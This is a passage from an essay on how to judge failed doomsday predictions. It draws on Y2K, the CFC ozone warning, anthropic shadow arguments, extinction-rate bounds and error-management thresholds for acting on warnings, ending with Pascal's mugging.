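Quiggin recommends "fix on failure" for most systems, which means repairing them only after they break. American surveys before the new year support this up to a point, because over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults and the public had noticed almost none of them. Bennett later said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. That may be true, but faults that people could hide were too small to bring down a civilisation. The Sheffield error is a better objection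 to Quiggin, because the laboratory could not fix a failure that it hadn't noticed.

Few of the people who have judged the Y2K episode are disinterested. The Senate committee that decided the money had been well spent had urged people to spend it. Quiggin had predicted in newspaper columns that little would happen. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, Quiggin remarks that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that nobody carried out a serious evaluation. When pressed by programmers in the comments, Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded in big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

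The Y2K predictions need separate verdicts. The prediction that society would collapse was false. Most of the fear about embedded chips was also groundless, and the experience of countries that barely checked theirs is good evidence of that. Engineers probably averted costly failures in large business and government systems. Y2K therefore belongs on a list of failed doomsday claims, but it doesn't show that the programmers who warned about their own employers' software were wrong.

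### The ozone layer

All countries share the same ozone layer, so nobody can compare countries that protected it with countries that didn't. The evidence has to come from chemistry, measurement and models.

In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Rowland and Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer. In September 1974 Rowland and Molina called for a complete ban on releasing CFCs, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme.

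The chemical manufacturer DuPont responded in 1975 with a full-page advertisement asking for more facts before a valuable industry was "hypothesized out of existence", and one of its senior officials called the science "pure science fiction". These details come from *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an article by the environmental campaign group EIA, which also says that a trade magazine hinted that the two chemists worked for the KGB.

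Other scientists were also unreceptive. According to the New Statesman (2012), hardly any university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, and James Lovelock, now revered by environmentalists, asked for "a bit of British caution". At one point Rowland announced new results that weakened the case against CFCs. This probably delayed a ban, but an honest investigator should report such results.

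Someone judging the prediction in 1984 could have noted that ten years had passed without an obvious disaster. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on a framework convention that year and, in September 1987, on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production (Rowland, *This Week's Citation Classic*, 1987).

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues estimated what the treaty prevented by simulating a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 in the simulation, nearly two-thirds of the ozone was gone, the hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and a second hole had formed over the Arctic. In cities as far from the poles as Washington, five minutes of sun was enough to cause sunburn, and DNA-damaging ultraviolet radiation was up by 650%.

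These figures depend on the assumed growth, which national laws or cheaper substitutes might have slowed even without a treaty. *It's official*, a blog post about the study, notes that the model also left out sea warming from the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases. The exact damage in 2065 is therefore uncertain.

The case that people averted a disaster doesn't depend on the exact amount. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements confirmed the chemistry, and the damage had begun before governments acted. Since the treaty, the amount of CFCs in the air has fallen about as fast as scientists expected, and the ozone hole has stopped growing. If CFCs were harmless, there would be no reason to expect the hole to stop growing as they declined. Y2K has no equally clear record of damage growing and then stopping as people removed the cause. Even so, the ozone warning was about cancer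 and damaged ecosystems, so it doesn't count as a doomsday claim that almost came true.

### A doctor who is wrong three times

For its first ten years, the ozone warning was easy to mock for being early. Scott Alexander defends such warnings in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), using the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg, again without harm. The patient now considers the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction each time it doesn't.

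How the drug kills determines whether three safe doses should reassure the patient. Suppose there is a fatal dose, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,000 mg. At the start, the chance that it lies between 500 and 1,000 mg is 500/2,000, or 1/4. Surviving 500 mg rules out every lower value and leaves a range of 1,500 mg, so the chance that increasing the dose to 1,000 mg kills the patient rises to 500/1,500, or 1/3.

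If every trial instead carries the same unknown risk, whatever the dose, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of death on the first trial and a 1/5 chance on the fourth, after three survivals.

| Next dose | Chance of death if there is a fatal dose | Chance of death if every trial has the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 50% |
| 250 mg | 8% | 33% |
| 500 mg | 14% | 25% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% | 20% |

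The patient reasons as if the right-hand column applied, which would be sensible for someone taking 100 mg repeatedly. But each dose is larger than any before it, and the last step is the biggest. Going from 500 mg to only 750 mg would carry a risk of 1/6. So when someone points to a run of safe outcomes, it helps to ask whether the next step repeats what people have already done or goes beyond it.

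The left-hand column assumes that some dose up to 2,000 mg is fatal, which a sceptic might dispute. Suppose the patient begins with an even chance that the drug is harmless throughout that range. Surviving 500 mg should then lower the chance that it is dangerous at all from 50% to 43%, but the chance that the step to 1,000 mg kills still rises from 12.5% to about 14%. The patient therefore has reason to trust the doctor's general theory a little less, but no reason to feel safer about the next dose.

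### Warnings that never come due

Readers of Alexander's essay objected that the example works because almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose. Nobody has shown that every predicted disaster has a similar threshold. A preacher can say that the Rapture is coming eventually and might come now, and no number of years without a Rapture will refute that. If "not yet" is always an acceptable answer, the passage of time can never count against the warning, and the warner needs other grounds for confidence.

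A warner can meet this objection by saying in advance when the danger should appear and how likely it is at each stage. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. They should still be 98% sure after 500 quiet days, 91% sure after 900, and only about 50% sure after 990. If day 1,000 passes without the event, the prediction was wrong. But over the first 990 quiet days, the chance that the event will happen the next day rises from 0.1% to about 5%, so the last ten days are the worst time to stop watching, even though the prediction has become much less likely to be right.

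This commitment separates a premature warning from an endlessly deferred one. The doctor could have said at the start that the fatal dose was probably below 2,000 mg, and that surviving 2,000 mg would prove this wrong. If a warner extends the range only after reaching its end, the first prediction failed and the extension is a new prediction, so both should be counted.

Some real dangers have no deadline. A large asteroid will probably hit the Earth again if nobody deflects it, but no one can name the century from the general rate of impacts. Someone who warns about such a danger can still commit to a yearly rate and give evidence for it, such as craters and telescope surveys, that others can check without waiting for the impact. They should also say which findings would lower the rate. If they can name neither a period nor a finding that would change their mind, listeners have no obligation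 to trust them. Warnings about AI, which were part of what Alexander had in mind, need to meet the same standard.

### Smaller harms that came true

In the 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right", the blogger algon33 reviews some of the examples people use to mock doomsayers and finds that the predicted harms often occurred. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffeehouses produced revolutionaries, and books made people worse at reciting long poems from memory. algon33 also asserts, without offering evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

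algon33 admits that the warners got many details wrong and often missed the benefits, which in algon33's view were larger than the harms. Someone who said that coffeehouses would destroy society was partly right about the unrest and wrong about its extent. The textile workers were simply right, if what they feared was losing their jobs, but that was an alarm and not a doomsday claim.

Readers of the essay made a similar complaint. One commenter distinguished predictions of moral decline from predictions of apocalypse, and said algon33's examples are nearly all of the first kind. Another called the examples cherry-picked and listed some failed predictions, including the fear that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. A third replied that the essay was still a fair answer to the common feeling that doomsayers have *always* been wrong. All three have a point. A few true warnings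 are enough to disprove "always", but hand-picked examples, like the story about coffee, can't show how often warnings come true.

Partial credit can also be given too generously, because nearly every large change harms somebody and a vague warning will usually match some harm. To earn partial credit, a warner should have named the kind of harm beforehand and been right about its cause. The errors in Sheffield would count in favour of someone who predicted in 1998 that unrepaired software would miscalculate patients' ages and corrupt their test results, but not someone who predicted that the same two-digit dates would make civilisation collapse.

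## Whether humanity's survival so far counts as evidence

The record of past predictions cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction because, as Rode and Fischbeck noted, nobody would be left to record one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this point to object to the dismissal rule. Ryan Briggs had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world and, as far as we know, have always been wrong. The post replies that people can only ever notice the failures, and that for all we know, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

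The objection applies only to extinction, since survivors could record a collapse. But it could undermine the simplest argument for staying calm, that humanity has already survived for a very long time.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known version of this argument. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly by counting past events. The paper argues that this method systematically underestimates the frequency of any catastrophe that would destroy the people doing the counting.

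The reasoning is easiest to follow in an earlier paper, Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which considers a single supervolcanic eruption. Let *P* be the chance that the eruption happens in some period of the past, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. Ćirković takes *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them.
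2. People are still alive on all 500 quiet planets, but on only 50 of the others.
3. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, 50 have an eruption in their history. That is one in 11.

In symbols:

P(eruption, given that we exist) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody can survive one, every surviving population finds no such eruption in its past, whatever the value of *P*. Ćirković concludes that the past gives no basis for confidence about completely destructive events.

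Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply the idea to physics. Some people feared that a particle accelerator might create a black hole or trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such events are very rare. Even if a catastrophe sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who remained would look back on an unbroken past, as we do.

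They looked instead for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. The other planets in the solar system haven't collapsed into black holes, and astronomers can see very old stars that are still intact. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way because nobody could see it coming, so they used the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, planets that formed late would seldom last long enough to produce observers, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Nature also produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

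### Two effects that cancel

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. In his model, one person lives in each generation until life ends. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows *Q* and can count past eruptions from the rock record. Thomas thinks Jack should estimate *P* from the frequency he observes, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin by tossing it many times.

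Thomas accepts that people seldom survive histories with many eruptions, so survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. The two effects cancel out, and Thomas thinks the earlier papers were wrong because they accounted only for the bias in the record.

The evidence from survival is easiest to see when every catastrophe is fatal. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction per generation is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%, at the higher risk, and 0.999^100, or about 90%, at the lower one. On learning that 100 generations have passed, they should therefore reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 29%. That change is modest, but after 1,000 generations the odds would be about 8,500 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Survivors see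 an unbroken past in either case, but there are far fewer of them where the risk is high.

A numerical example also shows how the cancelling works when some eruptions are survivable. Suppose that people survive one eruption in ten, that Jack thinks the rate is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per generation, and that he finds exactly one eruption in 11 generations.

| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 | Odds |
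|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

All the evidence together makes the lower rate far more likely, although the middle row alone would suggest that the true rate is much higher than the record shows. The final odds would also be 72 to 1 if eruptions were harmless, so their deadliness doesn't affect what Jack should infer from the count. Ćirković's factor of 5.5 correctly answers a different question. If the rate is 1 in 2, survivors will typically find eruptions in one generation out of 11. It doesn't follow that survivors who find such a record should infer a rate of 1 in 2, because worlds with that rate hardly ever have survivors.

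The anthropic shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher recruits ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100 is almost no evidence about the diet, since the researcher would have found ten centenarians anyway. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Thomas uses both cases to show that we can't draw a conclusion from the resemblance until we know how the sample came about.

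To decide which case is closer, Thomas adds a Martian named Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack and faces no risk of extinction. Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so its survival is plainly evidence for her that the eruption rate is low. Jack and Jill can share every fact about the Earth's history and the eruptions. Jack then has only to learn that he is Jack and not Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely at one eruption rate than at another. So if Jill should believe that the rate is low, Jack should too.

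Toby Crisford had made the same cancelling argument earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and added a test with two guns. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives, then chooses a gun for a second round. The strategy of keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for switching. If players learned nothing from surviving the first round, their choice of gun for the second wouldn't matter. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments that people must treat their own existence as given, accepted that this view looked incoherent, because a player can't ignore the risk of death when learning from the first round and then count it when choosing a gun for the second. But Moss remained uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence".

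### How to count observers

Thomas's conclusion assumes that confidence in an eruption should match its known chance, just as someone who knows that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads should normally be 30% confident of heads. But eruptions, unlike most coin tosses, affect how many people ever live, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place among observers would adjust the probabilities for that reason. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about chance in the ordinary way without first settling those theories, but expects this to be controversial.

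Under the self-sampling assumption, one of the two leading theories, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers in their world. Under the other, the self-indication assumption, they should also consider worlds with more observers more likely. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) applies both to an example in which the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two were equally likely beforehand. Under either theory, people who find themselves alive afterwards should favour the 10% figure by 90 to 1.

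That ratio is the 90% chance of survival divided by the 1% chance, so it depends on the extreme figures Taylor chose. If Taylor had compared a 30% risk of extinction with a 10% risk, survival would have favoured the lower risk by only 9 to 7. Surviving the Cold War is some evidence that the period was less dangerous than it might have been, but doesn't show that it was safe.

The two theories agree here because every surviving world in Taylor's example has the same population. They can differ when the possible futures vary in length. In an online discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a reader called trammell worked through a world that lasts at most three years, with a yearly extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10. Someone who starts out thinking the two risks equally likely and finds themselves in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk to about 40% under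 self-sampling and 36% under self-indication, so survival is reassuring under both theories.

Crisford found that the anthropic shadow can return, but only if there are so many inhabited planets that somebody survives somewhere whatever the risk, and if people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Crisford considers that restriction arbitrary. It isn't clear whether "the same point" would mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak.

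Researchers still disagree about which comparison group to use. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a new method and argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. If they are right, that counts against a group as narrow as the one the shadow argument requires. They have yet to provide their formal theory of these groups, so the question remains open. On present arguments, though, Thomas has the better case, and people may treat humanity's survival as evidence.

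For natural hazards, the dispute makes little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 95% confidence that cosmic catastrophes are, on average, at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas uses survival directly as evidence and gets 4.5 billion years.

### Hazards that our ancestors did not face

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including dangers nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, since at that rate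 the chance would be about 10%. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, which suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow biased their bounds. Humans may have needed a long time to become able to study their past, in which case only long histories ever get studied. In the researchers' simplest model, this loosened the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias is limited because, in a very dangerous world, most of the few populations that became scientific would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. It becomes severe only if science almost never develops early, which the researchers consider implausible. They also found their bounds consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which human survival did not depend on.

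Whichever view of the shadow is right, survival is evidence only about hazards humanity has faced. Someone who has lived to 60 without a road accident on an island with no cars has learned nothing about the dangers of driving. Humanity has survived 200,000 years of exposure to asteroids and volcanoes, but it has no comparably long record with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history.

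Humanity's long record of survival is still evidence about old hazards that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity. For this to be true, by the same bounds, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to explain how.

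Roughly 80 years without a nuclear extinction can rule out a constant yearly risk much above 4%, if we approximate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of years. A 1% yearly risk would be consistent with that record and still alarming. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026), which models nuclear danger using documented close calls, estimates a yearly hazard between about 0.1% and 1% for civilisations that keep their weapons on high alert. The hazard appears to have fallen since the Cold War, but too few years have passed since then to tell us much about its present level.

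The past record can also be evidence about the risk from a new technology if nature has long been doing the same thing. Tegmark and Bostrom could therefore extend their bound to particle accelerators, because similar collisions happen in nature. They could not extend it to engineered microorganisms, because nobody has found a natural equivalent of a laboratory that designs viruses to spread and kill.

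### The missing true cases

The record of failed doomsday claims has another gap. To judge a detector, we need to know how often it goes off when there is no danger and how often it goes off when there is. If no true doomsday has ever occurred, history can tell us only about the first. Similarly, if burnt toast has set off a smoke alarm ten times in a house that has never had a fire, the owner knows that it gives false alarms, but not whether it would go off in a fire. This gap doesn't depend on how observers are counted, and it would remain even if the records had been kept by an observer who could have outlived humanity.

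The missing figure affects what a listener should believe. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves a real danger of extinction, and a group of warners raises the alarm in 10% of the other cases.

| Chance that the group would warn of a real danger | Probability that the danger is real, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.01% |

In a world that has never had a doomsday, all three groups would have the same record of false alarms and no successes. Yet a warning from the top group makes the danger about nine times as likely, one from the middle group leaves the probability unchanged, and one from the bottom group lowers it slightly. So the Cold Button Issues blogger is right that preachers might be very good at detecting the end of the world. But they also announce it when it isn't coming, and that alone limits how far anyone should trust them. Even if a group never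 missed a real danger, its warning could raise the probability only to about 1% in this example, or to about 9% if it gave false alarms in only 1% of cases.

The gap is also a problem for people who issue warnings, because they have never been able to check their methods against a real case. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note that there is no historical record for catastrophes on this scale, and they rely partly on an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that such estimates are probably very subjective and unreliable, and nobody had tested beforehand how well the participants estimated probabilities.

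The closest we can come to testing doomsday claims is to check whether similar people using the same methods have detected smaller dangers, much as an owner tests a smoke alarm with a smouldering match. Rowland and Molina's warning about CFCs shows that atmospheric chemists could identify a global hazard more than ten years before governments agreed to limit it. That is a reason to listen to atmospheric chemists about the atmosphere, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could recognise a danger from engineered viruses in time.

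## Setting the threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

If a smoke alarm has only ever gone off for burnt toast, a householder can sensibly check the kitchen while expecting to find toast again, because checking takes a minute and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. Comparing these losses gives a threshold probability. When a warning is more likely than that to be true, heeding it leads to a smaller loss, on average, than dismissing it.

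Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true. *F* is the cost of a false alarm, meaning everything people lose by heeding a warning of a danger that isn't real. *M* is the net cost of a miss, meaning whatever people lose by dismissing a true warning beyond what they would have lost by heeding it. The threshold follows in three steps:

1. Heeding is a mistake only if the warning is false, so mistaken heeding costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average.
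2. Dismissing is a mistake only if the warning is true, so mistaken dismissal costs *pM* on average.
3. Heeding is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If *F* is 1 and *M* is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The table gives the costs for one batch of warnings above that threshold and one below it.

| | 100 warnings, one of them true | 2,000 warnings, one of them true |
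|---|---|---|
| Cost of heeding them all | 99 | 1,999 |
| Cost of dismissing them all | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of warnings that dismissal gets right | 99% | 99.95% |

Someone who dismisses every warning is nearly always right in both columns. In the first column, though, they lose ten times as much as someone who heeds every warning, while in the second they lose half as much. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to act on a warning.

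McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive essentially the same threshold and write it as 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a person who won't act until a disaster is more likely than not is treating them as equally bad. The threshold falls to 9% when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and to 0.1% when it is a thousand times as bad. Most of the fall happens at low values of *z*, so extreme stakes aren't needed to justify a good deal of caution.

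### False alarms from a well-set alarm

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies this reasoning to pain, vomiting, panic and other bodily defences. Suppose an impala hears a noise that might be a lion behind a bush. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000 on average. Nesse's threshold is the loss from the defence divided by the harm it prevents, which is equivalent to *F*/(*F* + *M*). The impala should therefore run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. If it runs from noises right at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights will be unnecessary.

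Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. When a defence does much less harm than the danger it guards against, a well-adjusted system gives many false alarms. Suppose that one cue in ten comes from a real danger, that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that dangerous cues are on average two standard deviations stronger than harmless ones. Nesse calculates that 89% of the animal's responses would be false alarms. If better senses doubled the separation between the two kinds of cue, 65% still would be. So, as on the two volcanic islands, a long run of false alarms doesn't show whether a detector of rare dangers is good or broken.

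Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the idea to human judgement. They propose that if one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than another over many generations, natural selection should have favoured minds that tend to make the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes overall. For example, they predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, because trusting the wrong man used to harm a woman more than doubting the right one. In a survey of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated other men's at 3.96. The result fits the prediction, but it doesn't show which sex was wrong, or that evolution caused the difference.

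McKay and Efferson object that when one error is worse than the other, this justifies cautious behaviour but not mistaken beliefs. They imagine George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that he should approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, he should approach all of them, even though he will be slapped 98% of the time. He can do this while knowing the exact odds. A biased belief helps only if something prevents people from holding an accurate one.

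The same goes for doomsday claims. A government can pay astronomers to look for asteroids while believing that none will hit this century. But we shouldn't *believe* that extinction is coming just because it would be so bad.

We also can't rely on our instincts to set the threshold. Natural selection adjusted them to recurring dangers that some of our ancestors survived. Nesse describes how evolved responses can go wrong when the surroundings change. For most of our history low blood pressure usually meant dehydration, so the kidneys retain fluid when a failing heart pumps too little blood, which makes the condition worse. Many people with a phobia of snakes live in cities, where they hardly ever see one. A modern doomsday claim is even further from what our instincts evolved to handle. It usually arrives as an argument, heeding it may cost billions of dollars, and extinction leaves no survivors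 to pass on better instincts. So neither dread nor calm is good evidence of whether a claim deserves action.

### What a false alarm costs

Small losses from a precaution can add up to a large one when people repeat it often enough. Nesse's example is the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000, but the city loses the parking space every day. Nesse suggests that a town might be safer if it installed parking meters beside its hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

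In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that false alarms about the end of the world can themselves be catastrophic, whereas many people assume that they lead at worst to some unnecessary precautions. His example is the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that, in his account, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Another example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. This is a threshold argument with a very large *M*, but the precaution was a war, so *F* was also very large.

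Some scholars of international relations have defended a bias towards alarm. *The evolution of error*, by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, lists a 1998 argument by Philip Tetlock that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' hostility and arm itself than to trust them and risk an attack. That may be good advice for one state whose neighbours have peaceful weapons policies. But if two rivals both follow it, each sees the other's new weapons as proof of hostility, and the false alarm makes an attack more likely.

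Pinker also argues that money, intelligence and worry are limited, and that a long list of exotic threats distracts people from climate change and nuclear war. The threshold formula doesn't account for this, because it treats each warning separately. If a government receives 50 warnings and the precautions for each would take 3% of its budget, it can't heed them all, even if all are above the threshold. Heeding one then means giving up the protection that the same money would have bought against another. This is a good reason to rank threats, but a government has to learn something about a threat before it can rank it, so the argument gives little support to dismissing doomsday claims without examining them.

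Pinker worries most about fatalism, since people who think humanity is doomed may see no point in making sacrifices to save it. In a 2013 survey of four English-speaking countries, a majority of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show whether predictions of doom made them feel this way or whether people who already felt this way were more likely to believe the predictions. Rowland and Molina's warning about CFCs called for specific action, which governments eventually took, so fatalism isn't the only possible response. Still, fatalism belongs in *F* to the extent that false alarms cause it. The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms, also belongs in *F*.

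All this can change the threshold greatly. If the full cost of a false alarm is 100 instead of 1, and *M* is still 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%.

Delaying a useful technology also harms people, although we can seldom name them. Suppose a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, and two years of extra testing would remove any risk of disaster. If the danger isn't real, 20,000 people die because of the delay.

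| Net deaths if the danger is real and nobody waits | Probability above which waiting saves lives on average |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 400,000 |

These figures assume that waiting would remove the danger completely. If waiting would only halve the danger, the thresholds roughly double, because the same delay gives half the protection. If waiting wouldn't reduce the danger at all, no probability of disaster would justify it, however many lives are at stake.

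The economist Tyler Cowen thinks we should go ahead with artificial intelligence even though nobody can predict what it will do. He points out that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press either, and it was good that people went ahead with them. Scott Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't lead to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, we could list a hundred things its crew might want, only one of which was to kill us, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%. Alexander is right, but Cowen's examples are still useful evidence about *F*. If people can't foresee a new technology's benefits any better than its dangers, a list of known benefits will probably understate what we lose by delaying.

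### A low bar for large dangers

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the opposite emphasis, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price thinks even experts forget this, and wants a slogan for it as familiar as "correlation is not causation". Price's main target is a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing.

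Price's example of a warning that deserved more attention came before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the company overruled its engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put it at about 1 in 100. The remark about April was a complaint about the delay a false alarm would cause, and it exaggerated that delay, because the engineers wanted to wait only for warmer weather.

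Price argues that when one error is worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Emergency rooms do the reverse with suspected heart attacks, accepting a very high rate of false alarms so that they miss as few real ones as possible. By the same reasoning, dismissing a warning of human extinction requires a much stronger case than continuing to consider it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

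This benchmark is hard to use. A flight lasts a few hours, and it isn't clear whether the equivalent for AI is a year, a new model or the whole future of the technology. The aviation figure also reflects a tradeoff between safety and the amount of flying, since airlines could have even fewer accidents if they flew less. Price writes mostly about *M* and gives no estimate of *F*. That matters because "taking a risk seriously" could mean anything from reading a report to halting an industry, and the threshold for halting an industry is far higher.

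### When the stakes have no limit

Nesse has called the smoke detector principle just a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth believing in God at almost any odds. The comparison points to a problem with the threshold. As *M* grows, *F*/(*F* + *M*) approaches zero, so anyone can get a claim over the threshold by predicting a bigger disaster.

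Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in full. The threat becomes less probable as the number grows, but a short formula can define a vastly larger number, so the probability falls much more slowly than the number of threatened deaths grows. Yudkowsky was sure that paying was wrong but couldn't find the flaw in the reasoning for it, and he asked philosophers for help.

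In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. On average, the deal gains Pascal nearly 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet.

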